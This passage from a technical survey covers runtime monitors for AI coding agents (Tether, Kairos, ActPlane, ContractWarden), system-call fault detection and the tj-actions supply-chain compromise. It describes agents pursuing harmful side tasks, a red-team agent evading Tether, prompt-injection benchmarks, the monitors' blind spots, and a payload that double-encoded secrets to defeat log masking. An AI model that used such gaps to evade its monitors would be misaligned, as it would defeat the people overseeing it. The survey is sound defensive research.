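Unlike the detectors that King and colleagues tested, a monitor that blocks actions can't wait until the session ends. But it's often hard to tell from a command's text what it will do. `python3 build.py` could compile a project, delete it or upload it, depending on the script and any programs the script starts. Running the command and recording its system calls would show what it does, but the command may already have deleted the project.

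One way to block a command based on its effects is to run it first where those effects can be undone. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that runs each command an agent proposes on top of a disposable file layer, works out from the system calls what the command did, and then decides whether to keep the results. Security researchers have tried such speculative execution on untrusted programs since at least 2003. Tether applies it to agents and adds labels that persist from one command to the next.

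### Running a command provisionally

Tether handles each command in four steps:

1. It places a temporary layer over the real file system. The command can read the real files, but all its changes go into the temporary layer.
2. It uses `strace` to record the system calls of the command and the processes it starts.
3. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request while Tether checks the actions so far against a policy. The proxy then forwards the request or drops it.
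4. When the command ends, Tether either copies the changes to the real file system or discards them, depending on the policy's verdict.

Network requests need a separate step because many commands can't finish without a reply. Tether therefore has to allow or block a request while the command is still running, using only the calls it has recorded so far. If something later in the command violates the policy, Tether can discard the file changes, but it can't recall a request the proxy has already forwarded.

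Some commands leave a process running in the background. Tether pauses the process and then resumes or terminates it according to the verdict. But `strace` stops when the main command exits, so Tether has no record of what a resumed process does. A cautious policy can forbid background processes altogether.

### From system calls to labels

Tether reduces the trace to 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading. It can't follow data inside a process, so it relies on which files the process has read. When a process writes to a file, Tether infers a write if the process has read no other files, a copy if it has read one, and a combination if it has read several. If the process sends data to a server, Tether infers an upload of every file the process has read. If the process prints something, Tether treats all those files as seen by the agent, because the agent receives the output.

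Tether deliberately overestimates how far data has spread. A script that reads `a.txt` and then writes an unrelated line to `b.txt` counts as copying data from the first file to the second. The overestimate causes some false alarms, but it means Tether doesn't have to infer where each byte came from.

The labels that earlier systems used only to attribute actions serve here to enforce a policy. Tether keeps a security state with three parts:

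S = ⟨T, P, σ⟩

T is the context label, which reflects the most restricted data the agent has seen. P is the agent's privilege, either ordinary user or administrator. σ gives the label of each resource, such as a file or a server. The policy's confidentiality labels run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. A second scale, from Trusted to Untrusted, records whether data came from a reliable source. Both scales follow the same update rules.

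The main updates are below, where ⊔ means the more restrictive of two labels.

| Action | Update |
|---|---|
| The agent reads file r | T becomes T ⊔ σ(r) |
| The agent writes to file r | σ(r) becomes σ(r) ⊔ T |
| A command copies file s to file d | σ(d) becomes σ(s) ⊔ loc(d) |

Here loc(d) is a label for the location of the folder that contains d. Reading can raise the context label because the agent could later repeat anything it has seen. Writing can raise the file's label because the text may come from the agent's context. Copying passes a label from one file to another and leaves T unchanged, since `cp` doesn't show the agent what it copies. The copied label replaces the destination's old label because the new contents replace the old ones.

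### The same upload, allowed and then denied

Sistla and colleagues illustrate the rules with a company's server inventory, `data/servers.csv`, which the user has labelled Sensitive. The agent also has a harmless status report, `scratch/report.txt`, labelled Public. A simple rule allows an upload only if the file's label is Public. The agent then proposes three commands:

| Command | Inferred action | Verdict | Report's label afterwards |
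|---|---|---|---|
| `curl --json @scratch/report.txt https://api.github.com` | Upload the report | Allow | Public |
| `cp data/servers.csv scratch/report.txt` | Copy the inventory over the report | Allow | Sensitive |
| The first command again | Upload the report | Deny | Sensitive |

The first and third commands are identical and use the same program, file and server, so a fixed allowlist has to allow both or deny both. Tether can treat them differently because the copy in between changed the report's label.

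The same rule covers indirect copies. If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report, both files get the Sensitive label. The agent can still copy a public template to another file and upload that. Under the update rule, copying the public template over the report would make the report Public again.

Without labels, a monitor would have to reconstruct these routes from a log of past events. Sistla and colleagues compare Tether with Dogwood, a policy engine from Amazon Web Services that works this way. Dogwood needs a separate pattern for each combination of copying actions. With m kinds of copying action, covering chains of up to k copies takes

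m + m² + … + mᵏ

patterns. Three kinds of action and chains of up to four copies would need 120. One broad rule could instead deny the upload of any file written after the agent read the inventory, but that would block the public template too.

The simple rule would not stop an agent that has seen the inventory from putting its contents directly into a request instead of uploading a file. The researchers' fuller policy therefore checks the context label as well as the file's label before an upload.

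This is awkward for the user in the example, who wants the agent to read the inventory for local checks and also upload harmless reports. If a checking script reads the inventory and prints only "all entries valid", Tether counts the inventory as seen and raises T to Sensitive. No action lowers T again, so Tether would refuse every later upload to GitHub. Sistla and colleagues left out an action for lowering labels because their test policy did not need one. They say it would be easy to add, but somebody would still have to decide when it was safe to use.

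### Results on recorded sessions

The researchers tested Tether on recorded sequences of agent actions, called trajectories, from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest has 88 system-administration tasks and four harmful side tasks. LinuxArena has over 340 software-engineering tasks in ten environments, with 81 harmful side tasks. The agent does only its main task in a benign trajectory and also pursues a side task in an adversarial one.

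Sistla and colleagues rebuilt each environment and replayed the commands one by one. All tasks shared the same 24 rules, but the starting labels and the lists of permitted files and servers depended on each task's description. For comparison, the researchers tested Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a second language model reviews commands before they run, both with its default rules and with Tether's policy added.

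| Benchmark | Monitor | Attacks blocked | Benign trajectories blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| | Auto Mode | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| | Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Auto Mode | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
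| | Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

Tether was clearly better on MonitoringBenchHonest. On LinuxArena, Auto Mode with the added policy missed two attacks but interrupted a third as many harmless trajectories as Tether, so the better choice depends on how harmful a missed attack would be. Auto Mode did not detect attacks hidden inside scripts, as one would expect of a monitor that reads only the command.

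The comparison also favours Tether, because the researchers kept only trajectories whose actions Tether can model. A language model might have caught some of the attacks they left out.

Of Tether's 74 false positives, 50 involved unrequested edits to protected files, often during a package installation. Another seven involved unlisted servers. The researchers argue that Tether was right to stop both kinds of action and could ask the user instead of refusing. This is a reasonable reading of the policy, but asking would still interrupt the user during harmless work. The other 17 came from commands such as a recursive `grep`, which opens every file it searches, including secret ones. Tether then assumes that the agent has seen the secret files and refuses further actions.

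Tether's overall false-positive rate of 4.7 percent is close to the 5 percent in the earlier example of a company with 10,000 sessions, so nearly all of its refusals at that company would be false positives.

These rates may also be optimistic, because Sistla and colleagues tuned the policy on benchmark trajectories. They refined it with a language model, tested each version, and repeated the process until the policy no longer blocked too much harmless work. They set each task's labels and permitted lists without using the side tasks, but they don't report a separate test set for the shared rules. A policy written for a new environment would probably raise more false alarms at first.

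Replaying recordings also leaves out how the agent would respond to being blocked. In real use, a harmless agent might find an acceptable alternative, and a malicious one might try another route.

Sistla and colleagues give no latency figure. They say only that `strace` slowed their experiments, and they propose replacing it with an eBPF tracer. Without a measurement of the delay per command, it is hard to tell whether developers would tolerate Tether in daily work.

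### The attacks left out

The 100 percent recall applies only to the selected trajectories. The researchers first removed trajectories that depended on outside services they couldn't emulate, and those they couldn't replay to the end, for example because the benchmark's own software triggers the attack after the agent has finished. From the rest, they kept only those in which every action ran in the foreground and was of a kind that Tether models.

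The paper doesn't give the number of trajectories each step removed or how many of those were attacks, so readers can't calculate recall over all attacks from it.

Of the trajectories that the researchers could replay, 28.2 percent on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1 percent on LinuxArena required a judgement about content, such as whether an edit to a permitted file was malicious. Sistla and colleagues say that no formal runtime monitor could handle these. If attacks were as likely as other trajectories to require such a judgement, and Tether missed every attack that did, its recall could be at most about 72 percent on MonitoringBenchHonest and 78 percent on LinuxArena. These limits are rough because the percentages don't separate attacks from harmless work.

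Another 36.3 percent on MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5 percent on LinuxArena involved background processes or databases. Tether could intercept these with a stricter policy that forbids both, but many legitimate programs use a database, and the researchers report no false-positive rate for it.

### What the proofs cover

Tether's policy language is part of Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues used Lean to prove general properties of their rules. For example, adding a permissive rule can't override a denial, and a denied action leaves the security state unchanged. They also proved seven guarantees about the policy used in their experiments, all of which hold for sequences of any length.

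One guarantee is that Secret data never enters the agent's context. For the context label, the argument works by induction, which means showing that the claim is true at the start and that no permitted action can make it false:

- At the start, T is at most Sensitive.
- Only two actions can raise T: reading a resource and receiving data from a server.
- The policy denies both if the data's label is Secret.
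- So if T is at most Sensitive before a permitted action, it is at most Sensitive afterwards.

A language model can write the full proof, which doesn't matter much for reliability because Lean checks every step.

However, the proof covers the actions Tether infers, not the system calls themselves. It assumes that Tether has inferred every relevant action and that the user has labelled the files correctly. If a program moved the inventory in a way that Tether's tracer missed, the new file would keep its Public label and Tether would allow the upload, even though every theorem still held. The guarantees also depend on the kernel, the tracer, the temporary file layer and the proxy.

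The researchers tested the inference in two ways. First, a program generated chains of file operations with known effects, carried them out using varied commands, and compared Tether's labels and verdicts with the correct ones. Second, the researchers told an AI agent to get around the monitor on ten small tasks. The agent's success rate fell from 40 percent to zero over three versions of Tether as they fixed the gaps they found.

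This shows that testing can find errors that the proofs don't cover. Other errors may remain, because the researchers used one attacking model in a simple environment and excluded actions that Tether doesn't model.

### Holding an action until more evidence arrives

Tether has to accept or reject a command's file changes when the command ends, but the evidence of harm may appear several commands later. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that follows a setup guide from the web. One step in the guide is to install a pre-commit hook, a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many legitimate projects use such hooks, so blocking the installation could break harmless work.

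Besides allowing or refusing an action, Kairos can hold it. For example, when an agent adds a hook that runs on each commit, Kairos lets the agent continue in a temporary copy of its files that includes the hook. If the hook tries to send a private key to a server when the agent commits its code, Kairos refuses the request, and a second language model uses this evidence to reject the hook as well.

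Kairos uses a policy to decide on most actions without the second model. The policy releases an action if the values that control it, such as a destination, came from a trusted source and the data is allowed to go to that destination. It holds uncertain actions unless an explicit rule forbids them. Kairos can also hold some network requests by giving the agent a placeholder reply, but if the agent needs the real reply, Kairos must decide on the request immediately.

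On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections, Kairos reduced the attack success rate against a GPT-4.1 agent from 47.0 to 2.7 percent by holding actions. The agent completed 85.1 percent of harmless tasks. A version of Kairos that refused every uncertain action let the agent complete only 42.7 percent of these tasks and did not measurably improve security.

These results cover only the decision method. AgentDojo simulates its tools in memory, so the researchers connected Kairos through an adapter instead of using its file layer and network proxy. They measured those parts separately and found delays of about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.15 milliseconds per request. The second model increased token use by 17.7 percent on harmless tasks.

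Holding an action reduces a task's usefulness when later steps depend on that action. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks, those that continued past one held action retained 90 percent of their usefulness, while those that continued past two or more retained 62 percent. When Kairos discards a file, the agent's memory of creating it remains, so Kairos has to tell the agent that the action never took effect.

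### Rules that agents write

Kairos and Tether require someone to write a policy in advance. But many instructions that developers give to agents are too vague to enforce directly. For example, enforcing a rule to run the tests before committing code requires knowing which command runs the tests in that project.

*ActPlane* proposes letting the agent fill in such details, because it has already read the project. The agent writes a rule that stops `git commit` unless `go test` has succeeded since the last change to a Go source file. An eBPF program in the kernel enforces the rule, even if a script runs the commit. Rules can block an operation beforehand, kill the process afterwards or just notify the agent. As with GoLeash, killing a process may come too late to prevent a short operation.

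An agent that writes its own rules could leave some out, so ActPlane distinguishes the agent's rules from those a user or operator loads before the agent starts. The agent can add restrictions to these preloaded rules but can't remove or weaken them. The agent's own rules help a cooperative agent avoid mistakes, but only the preloaded rules protect against a compromised one.

A study of instruction files from 64 popular projects found 1,361 statements about what an agent should do or avoid. It classed 45 percent as enforceable at the kernel. The rest concerned the contents of files or matters such as the agent's reasoning and style.

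They then tested 38 of the enforceable rules on 114 traces that broke a rule and 76 that complied. ActPlane led the agent to correct 86 of the 114 violations, compared with 38 to 44 for three methods that examine tool calls. When ActPlane gave the agent no explanations, it detected almost as many violations, but the agent corrected only 27.

With explanations, however, the number of compliant traces that ended in a wrongful intervention rose from 1 to 18 of the 76. The paper attributes 17 of these to overly broad rules, but that doesn't explain why the version without explanations did so much better with the same engine. Perhaps agents obeyed mistaken explanations but worked around unexplained errors.

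A separate test gave an agent 361 unsafe tasks, such as stealing credentials. Another model read each task's description and wrote rules before the agent started. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these (74 percent). It also intervened in 16 percent of the tasks in which the agent had behaved safely without it. The test is probably weak evidence about prompt injection, because the description often named the harmful action, while a real injection might reach the agent only after the rules were in place.

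ActPlane added 1.9 percent overhead to a replay of an agent's tool actions. Building the Linux kernel took 6.5 percent longer with 32 rules and up to 8.4 percent longer with 100. No rule fired during these measurements, so they exclude the overhead of handling a violation.

### Limits that a person authorises

*ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as Agent-Warden, takes a narrower approach. It describes a monitor that asks a person to choose one of three settings for each listed file or folder before a task begins. The `allow` setting adds no restriction, `deny` blocks access, and `no_egress` lets the agent use the file but cuts off network access for any process that reads it. A language model can suggest the settings, but they take effect only after the person confirms them.

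ContractWarden creates the task's first process but keeps it waiting until the kernel has installed the settings, so that the agent can't act before the restrictions apply. The `no_egress` mark then passes through files, pipes and local sockets to other processes. The kernel checks for the mark when a process opens a connection and again when it sends data, because a process could connect first and read the restricted file later.

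*ClawLess* (Lu, Liu et al., 2026) proposes a similar rule that blocks outgoing connections only after an agent reads a sensitive file. The paper points out that a policy that ignores history would have to forbid either reading the file or using the network from the start.

Cui and colleagues tested 19 security properties 30 times each, and ContractWarden passed all 570 runs. Like Agent-Warden's tests, these cover only paths that the researchers chose. ContractWarden doesn't protect files that nobody lists, and the researchers did no user study to test whether people would choose sensible settings.

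They also measured ContractWarden and ActPlane on the same file-reading workloads:

| Machine | ActPlane's overhead | ContractWarden's overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | 33–61% | 12–13% |
| Physical computer | 137–179% | 36–62% |

These figures are much higher than those in the *ActPlane* paper because the programs in this test did little except use files. In ActPlane's own measurements, opening a file took 0.58 microseconds without the monitor and 13.4 microseconds with 100 rules. The relative increase is large, but the delay is negligible for an agent that waits several seconds for each reply from its model. The results still suggest that ContractWarden has lower overhead for work with many file operations, such as searching a large project.

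The larger uncertainty is whether `no_egress` would suit a real agent. If an agent runs `cat` on a restricted file and reads the output through a pipe, then under the published rules the mark passes from `cat` through the pipe to the agent's own process. ContractWarden doesn't support exceptions for particular destinations, so an agent whose model runs on a provider's server would lose its connection to the model. Tether avoids this by restricting the agent's commands rather than the agent program, and Kairos avoids it by exempting traffic to the model provider. Cui and colleagues have not yet tested realistic agent workloads.

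## Detecting faulty code through its effects

The monitors in the previous section enforce rules about where data may go or what an agent may change, but faulty code can do harm without breaking those rules. Whether a trace reveals a fault depends on the fault's effects. A malfunction wastes resources or causes errors while the program runs. A vulnerability changes the program's system calls only when someone exploits it, and sometimes not even then. A logic error can produce the wrong result through calls that look normal.

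### Three faults in one file server

A hypothetical server keeps its customers' documents in `/srv/files`. Customers log in and ask for a document by name, and the server opens the file and sends it back.

Suppose the server never closes the files it has sent. Linux gives each file it opens the lowest free descriptor number, so in a server that closes its files and handles one request at a time, `openat` keeps returning the same number. In the faulty server, it returns 5, then 6, then 7. When the process reaches its limit, commonly 1,024 open descriptors, every further `openat` fails with "too many open files". A monitor could raise an alert long before that by counting the `openat` calls without a matching `close`.

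A path error is harder to find in advance. Suppose the server appends each requested name to `/srv/files/` without checking it. Ordinary requests then produce the same trace as in a correct server. But if somebody requests `../keys/server.key`, the server passes `/srv/files/../keys/server.key` to the kernel, where `..` means the parent folder, and the kernel opens `/srv/keys/server.key`. A rule that the server may serve files only from `/srv/files` would flag this even if nobody knew about the error. The monitor has to apply the rule to the resolved path, because the path in the call begins with `/srv/files/` and would pass a rule that checked only the beginning.

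Now suppose the server handles paths correctly but doesn't check who owns a document. Document 1042 belongs to Alice, and Bob is another customer.

| Request | Correct server | Faulty server |
|---|---|---|
| Alice asks for 1042 | Opens `1042.pdf` and sends it | Opens `1042.pdf` and sends it |
| Bob asks for 1042 | Sends a refusal | Opens `1042.pdf` and sends it |

The faulty server makes the same system calls when Bob downloads Alice's document as when Alice does. The kernel allows them because the server opens every file under its own account, regardless of who is asking. To detect the error, a monitor would need to know who sent each request and who owns each document, which are recorded in the login session and the server's database. A tester with that information can find the fault using two customer accounts, without a trace of the system calls. A monitor might notice if Bob downloaded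 thousands of documents, but it would not notice a single download.

### An agent that repeats a failing call

Zheng and colleagues used AgentSight, their monitor of model traffic and system calls, to study two malfunctions that resemble the unclosed files more than the other two faults. In one, a research agent they built with the small model GPT-4o mini called a web-search tool with incorrect arguments, received an error, and kept retrying the same command. AgentSight detected unusual resource use in the trace of API calls and passed the trace to its second model, which attributed the loop to a persistent tool error.

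The warning sign here came from API calls, not from the kernel. A tool can reject bad arguments inside the agent's own process, so a system-call trace alone might contain little more than repeated exchanges with the model's provider. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many times the agent retried before AgentSight detected the loop, how much time or money an early stop would have saved, or how often harmless retries would trigger the same alert. Agents sometimes have a good reason to repeat a failing command, such as waiting for a server to start.

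In the other case, six coding agents worked together on one software project, and AgentSight recorded 3,153 events after merging related ones. The agents responsible for the user interface and for testing sometimes had to wait for other work to finish. They also retried many times because several processes were competing for the same locked files. Kernel records seem more useful than an agent's own transcript for this problem, since processes compete for locks through the kernel and the transcript may contain only a slow or failed command.

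Zheng and colleagues go further and claim that application-level monitoring cannot observe these dynamics, but they report no comparison with the agents' transcripts. They also suggest that separating the agents' roles more clearly could reduce running time and token costs. That is plausible, but they give no results from a team with separate roles and don't report how much of the running time was spent waiting for locks.

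### Inferring a weakness from a harmless run

Some vulnerabilities leave signs before anyone exploits them. *OS-SANITIZER*, by Crump, Sihag and colleagues, describes a tool that looks for risky behavior in programs that are working normally. The tool applies 15 checks to all the software on a Linux machine, using eBPF programs attached to functions in the kernel and in shared libraries.

One example is a flaw in `os.RemoveAll`, the Go language's standard function for deleting a folder and its contents. Versions before May 2024 checked that a path was a folder and then opened it in a separate step. If an administrator ran the function on a folder that another user could modify, that user could replace a subfolder with a symbolic link to another location between the two steps. The function would then delete files in that location instead.

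The tool can report this danger even if Bob does nothing. One check follows the kernel as it resolves a path and records which users could change each folder in it. If somebody could redirect the operation, the tool reports the path and the users who could interfere. It also reports the call stack that led to the operation, so a developer can find the responsible line of code.

Crump and colleagues found 12 defects directly in widely used software, including Go, Docker and the Firefox browser. They found more than 30 others by manually investigating suspicious code that the tool had reported. The tool's recall is unknown because nobody knows how many defects the software contained. Some of the tool's reports concern intended behaviour. For example, a search-indexing program that runs as administrator has to read folders that ordinary users control.

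The overhead depends heavily on where a check attaches. Crump and colleagues ran each check against a small program that only repeated the risky operation. The check on redirected paths raised the time per repetition from 1.53 to 6.13 microseconds. A check on `memcpy`, a library function for copying memory, raised it from 0.07 to 9.96 microseconds, about 140 times as long. Real programs do other work between these operations, but many copy memory constantly, so the `memcpy` check would be much harder to leave running.

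None of the 15 checks compares a path with the folder an application is supposed to serve, or a document with its owner, so the tool would probably miss both the path error and the missing ownership check in the file server.

There is little direct evidence that system-call traces can reveal faulty code. The malfunctions reported in AgentSight are single cases, and many of the checks by Crump and colleagues use library functions instead of system calls. Neither group measured how well traces reveal flaws in code written by an AI agent. A more convincing test would run faulty programs and their repaired versions on the same requests, then measure a monitor's recall and false-positive rate when it has no labels identifying the faulty versions.

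### Removing calls that a program doesn't need

Operators can reduce the damage from an undiscovered flaw by blocking system calls that a program doesn't need. Docker does this with seccomp, Linux's system-call filter, but by default it blocks only about 50 calls and leaves more than 250 available. An attacker who takes over a program in a container can use any of the available calls to attack the kernel. Exploiting one known kernel vulnerability, CVE-2017-7308, requires two network calls, so an attacker can't exploit it from a program whose filter blocks either one.

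The difficulty is working out which calls a program needs. Recording them while the program runs misses calls that it makes only in rare situations, and blocking one of those could break the program. Analysing the code avoids such gaps but tends to include calls that the program never makes. Zhan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation*, combine code analysis with checks at run time. Their system, sysverify, builds the list in four steps:

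1. It disassembles the shared libraries and records every direct call from one function to another.
2. It uses the libraries' source code to estimate the targets of indirect calls, where the program selects a function while running. The estimate draws on which functions the code refers to by address and on the types of their parameters.
3. It works out which system calls each public library function can reach.
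4. It finds the library functions that the program uses and combines their system calls into one list. It adds any system calls that the program makes without a library.

The second step overestimates which system calls the program needs. Suppose an indirect call always leads to a function that writes a log, but a function that starts programs takes the same types of parameters. The list would then include `execve`, which the program never needs. Sysverify therefore treats system calls reached through indirect calls as suspicious. When the program makes one, code in the kernel reads the process's stack, reconstructs the path through the library functions and compares it with the call graph from the analysis. If the path doesn't match, the kernel blocks the system call.

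Operators can apply the same check only to calls that a program rarely makes. This keeps the overhead down and still obstructs an attacker who chains together fragments of the program's code to jump straight to a rare call. But as with GoLeash, an attacker might forge the stack.

Zhan and colleagues report that the approach mitigates about 71 known kernel vulnerabilities per program on average, with "very low overhead". The figure does not count attacks detected or bugs found in the programs themselves. In the file server, a filter that disallows `execve` would stop an exploit that tried to start a shell, but not the path error, because the server needs `openat` for every legitimate request and calls it through the same library code in both cases.

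### Blocking a flaw that is already known

Once somebody has described a vulnerability, an operator can write a more precise defence against it. When researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a vulnerability in Linux, the security team at Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, confirmed in an internal test that the behavioural detections it already had could identify the exploit. The team also searched 48 hours of earlier logs for signs that anyone had used it. Meanwhile, kernel engineers used the disclosed details to begin building a mitigation that would protect the servers without interrupting their work.

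On 23 November 2026, Cisco and OpenAI launched Shirudo, an open-source project mainly for building such mitigations. An AI agent can investigate a vulnerability, write a small program called a shield, and test it against both the exploit and ordinary requests. A person then decides whether to deploy it. Shirudo checks each shield's digital signature before loading it and uses a security chip to record which shields an operator has loaded or removed.

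The companies' main demonstration used Java4Shell, a vulnerability in OpenJDK, the software that runs most Java applications. The flaw is in a fast decoder for Base64, a way of writing binary data as text. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that a short, malformed ending makes the calculated output length fall below zero. The decoder then writes 64 bytes where it should write at most two, overwriting 62 bytes past the end of its buffer. Java correctly rejects the input, but only after corrupting its own memory.

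The overwrite happens inside the process and needs no system call. The security firm Calif, which found the flaw, developed an exploit that can also make the server return parts of its memory in a response. Those parts may contain passwords or keys, but the response could look like any other at the system-call boundary. If the attacker then ran code and started a shell, a monitor could record that unusual activity, though possibly after the keys had been stolen.

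In the test, OpenAI and Cisco used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write a shield that adds an input check to the Base64 decoder. They attached it to a running copy of Elasticsearch, a search server written in Java. When they tried the exploit, the shield rejected the malicious input and Elasticsearch kept running. Cisco (2026) says Shirudo also produced code that blocked attempts to exploit a recent flaw in PHP, another language widely used on servers.

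Both companies present Shirudo as an eBPF project, but the Java shield changed the application itself. According to Cybernews' *OpenAI, Cisco free Linux shield could mean trouble for cybersec start-ups*, Cisco's subsidiary Isovalent described the fix as Java bytecode (the instructions a Java runtime executes) injected into the running program. Linuxiac explains that Shirudo supports such changes for vulnerabilities that eBPF can't address effectively. Crump and colleagues likewise note that an eBPF program can observe a Java application's system calls but can't attach to its Java functions. The test is therefore evidence that Codex can write a working repair for a known flaw in a running Java program, but not that kernel events could have revealed the flaw.

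Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Cisco Release Open-Source Tool to Shield Unpatched Linux Systems* notes that this was a single test, designed and run by the project's builders. Elasticsearch was also less exposed than some other targets, because Infosecurity Magazine's *Java4Shell Vulnerability Allows Remote Attacks on Major Java Apps* lists it among the services that only an authenticated attacker can exploit. OpenAI's announcement doesn't report how much delay the shield added or how many legitimate requests it refused. Operators could already avoid the flaw by starting Java with the fast decoder switched off, so the shield's benefit was that they didn't have to restart the server.

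Shields for the kernel need a suitable place to attach. John Fastabend, an Isovalent engineer, said that his team often encountered vulnerabilities that had no such place. *Shielding running kernels against exploits with BPF*, a summary of his talk, concludes that the technique needs more attachment points to be fully effective. Shirudo is still pre-release software, and using it in production requires a specially patched kernel and a security chip.

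Shirudo can also interfere with existing monitors. Cruzado reports in *Cisco and OpenAI Launch Shirudo for Linux Runtime Security* that Falco's eBPF driver and Tetragon, Isovalent's earlier monitoring tool, cannot load their programs on a machine where Shirudo is enforcing its controls. Shirudo's developers also intend it for monitoring, so it may eventually replace some of those tools' functions. Until then, an operator who installs Shirudo to block a known flaw could lose the monitor most likely to detect new ones.

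## Monitoring in deployed systems

On 14 March 2025, a monitor on build machines raised an alert about `tj-actions/changed-files`, a compromised dependency that more than 23,000 code repositories used. It is a GitHub Action, a reusable step that developers add to the automated jobs that test and build their code, and it lists the files that a proposed change affects. *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, confirms the compromise and says it could disclose access keys, GitHub and npm tokens, and private RSA keys. CISA's alert doesn't mention how anyone discovered the compromise.

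### One new address in thousands of runs

Projects usually refer to an action by a tag, such as `v35`, which the action's maintainers can move to different code. The attacker stole a token with write access and used it to point every tag at one malicious commit (a saved version of the code). *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised* (Esler, 2025) reports that there were 361 tags.

Sharma (2025), in *Harden-Runner detection*, published the decoded payload. On Linux, it worked in four steps:

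1. `curl` downloaded a Python script from `gist.githubusercontent.com`, a GitHub address for sharing snippets of code.
2. The script, running as root, searched for `Runner.Worker`, the process that holds a job's secrets.
3. It read that process's memory through `/proc/{pid}/mem`, a special file that the kernel provides for each process.
4. Further commands picked out the secrets, encoded them twice in Base64 and printed them in the build log.

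GitHub normally masks secrets in build logs, but the double encoding bypassed the masking. Anyone could read the logs of public repositories. Sharma found no evidence that the payload also sent the secrets to a server.

Sharma works for StepSecurity, which makes Harden-Runner, the monitor that raised the alert. Harden-Runner records the outside connections that build jobs make and learns which destinations are normal. *When 'Changed Files' Changed Everything* (Kurmi, 2025), also from StepSecurity, reports that the baseline came from thousands of runs, none of which had contacted `gist.githubusercontent.com`.

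The alert was therefore for the download of the Python script, not the theft itself. If the attackers had embedded the script in the action, there would have been no download, and a baseline of network destinations would have flagged nothing. The attackers seem to have known how to do this, since Kurmi lists embedding code to avoid network connections among their techniques.

### What had already leaked

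Gil, Hahami and colleagues reconstructed the wider attack for the security company Palo Alto Networks in *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*. The table combines their times with those from Esler, Sharma and BeyondMachines, a second-hand account.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March, 15:10 | A Coinbase project runs a malicious version made for it and leaks a token with write access |
| 14 March, 16:57 | The attacker points all the tags at the malicious commit |
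| 14 March, 17:00 (Sharma) or 23:00 (BeyondMachines) | StepSecurity confirms that most versions are malicious |
| 14 March, 20:00 (Sharma) or 15 March, 02:00 (BeyondMachines) | StepSecurity finds public logs that contain secrets |
| 15 March, 14:00 | GitHub removes the action |

By Sharma's times, the confirmation came only about two minutes after the change of tags, which would be very fast for a human investigation. He also puts the start of the incident at around 16:00, almost an hour before Esler's time for the change. Semgrep's *Popular GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files is compromised* (2025), an analysis by another security company, dates from about 23:00 that evening. The alert therefore probably came within six hours of the change, but the published times don't allow a more precise estimate.

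Even an immediate alert would have come too late for the job that triggered it, because the payload went on to print the secrets in the same step. Harden-Runner can also block connections to unlisted destinations. If a project had enabled this, the download would have failed and Python would have had no script to run.

Earlier stages of the attack had gone unnoticed for months. Gil and colleagues traced the attack to a token that the attackers stole from another project in December 2024. On 11 March, the attackers replaced a tag in a second action, `reviewdog/action-setup`, for less than two hours, and in that time stole the token they later used against `changed-files`. StepSecurity reported the compromise of the `reviewdog` actions on 18 March, four days after its first alert. A different researcher warned Coinbase, which told Gil and colleagues that the attack had not damaged its project.

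The attack did much less damage than one would expect from the number of users. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, found 1,104 runs of relevant jobs during the attack, and 276 of them showed signs of exploitation. Those 276 runs exposed 603 secrets, but 466 were temporary GitHub tokens that expire when the job ends or within 24 hours. When GitGuardian tested the leaked secrets, it could verify only 1 percent as valid. Project owners had already deleted the logs of 256 runs, so the count of exploited runs may be too low.

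In a separate count with similar results, the security company Endor Labs found that 614 repositories had run the action in the relevant period and that 218 of them leaked secrets, according to Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories*.

### How far others confirm the account

Several independent groups confirm the compromise, but there is less independent evidence about the alert. Gil and colleagues credit StepSecurity with the detection. OSV's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025), a copy of GitHub's reviewed advisory, says an outgoing call to `gist.githubusercontent.com` triggered the alert. However, the advisory links to StepSecurity's recording of a reproduction, so this passage probably repeats the company's account.

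The account is still plausible, because the payload's first command contacts exactly that address. However, StepSecurity does not report in its posts how many other new destinations triggered alerts that week, or how many monitored projects ran the malicious code without an alert. This one success is therefore not enough to estimate Harden-Runner's false-positive rate or recall.

Build jobs also suit a learned baseline better than agents do, because they repeat the same steps with small changes.

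### From a kernel event to a Falco alert

Falco, an open-source monitor, mainly uses fixed rules instead of a learned baseline. When its kernel sensor records a system call, Falco adds details such as the process's name and ancestors, then tests the event against the condition in each rule. If a condition is true, Falco fills in a message and issues it as an alert.

The following illustrative rule is for a hypothetical coding agent whose process is called `codeagent`:

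```
- rule: Coding agent opens SSH private key
  desc: An agent or a program it started opens a private key
  condition: >
    open_read
    and fd.name startswith "/home/"
    and fd.name endswith "/.ssh/id_ed25519"
    and (proc.name = "codeagent" or proc.aname = "codeagent")
  output: "%proc.name opened %fd.name (command=%proc.cmdline)"
  priority: WARNING
```

Here `open_read` is Falco's shorthand for opening a file to read it, `fd.name` is the file's path, and `proc.aname` matches the name of any ancestor. Suppose the agent starts a shell, which runs `cat /home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519`. The kernel event has the right path, and `codeagent` is an ancestor of `cat`, so Falco issues this alert:

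`cat opened /home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519 (command=cat /home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519)`

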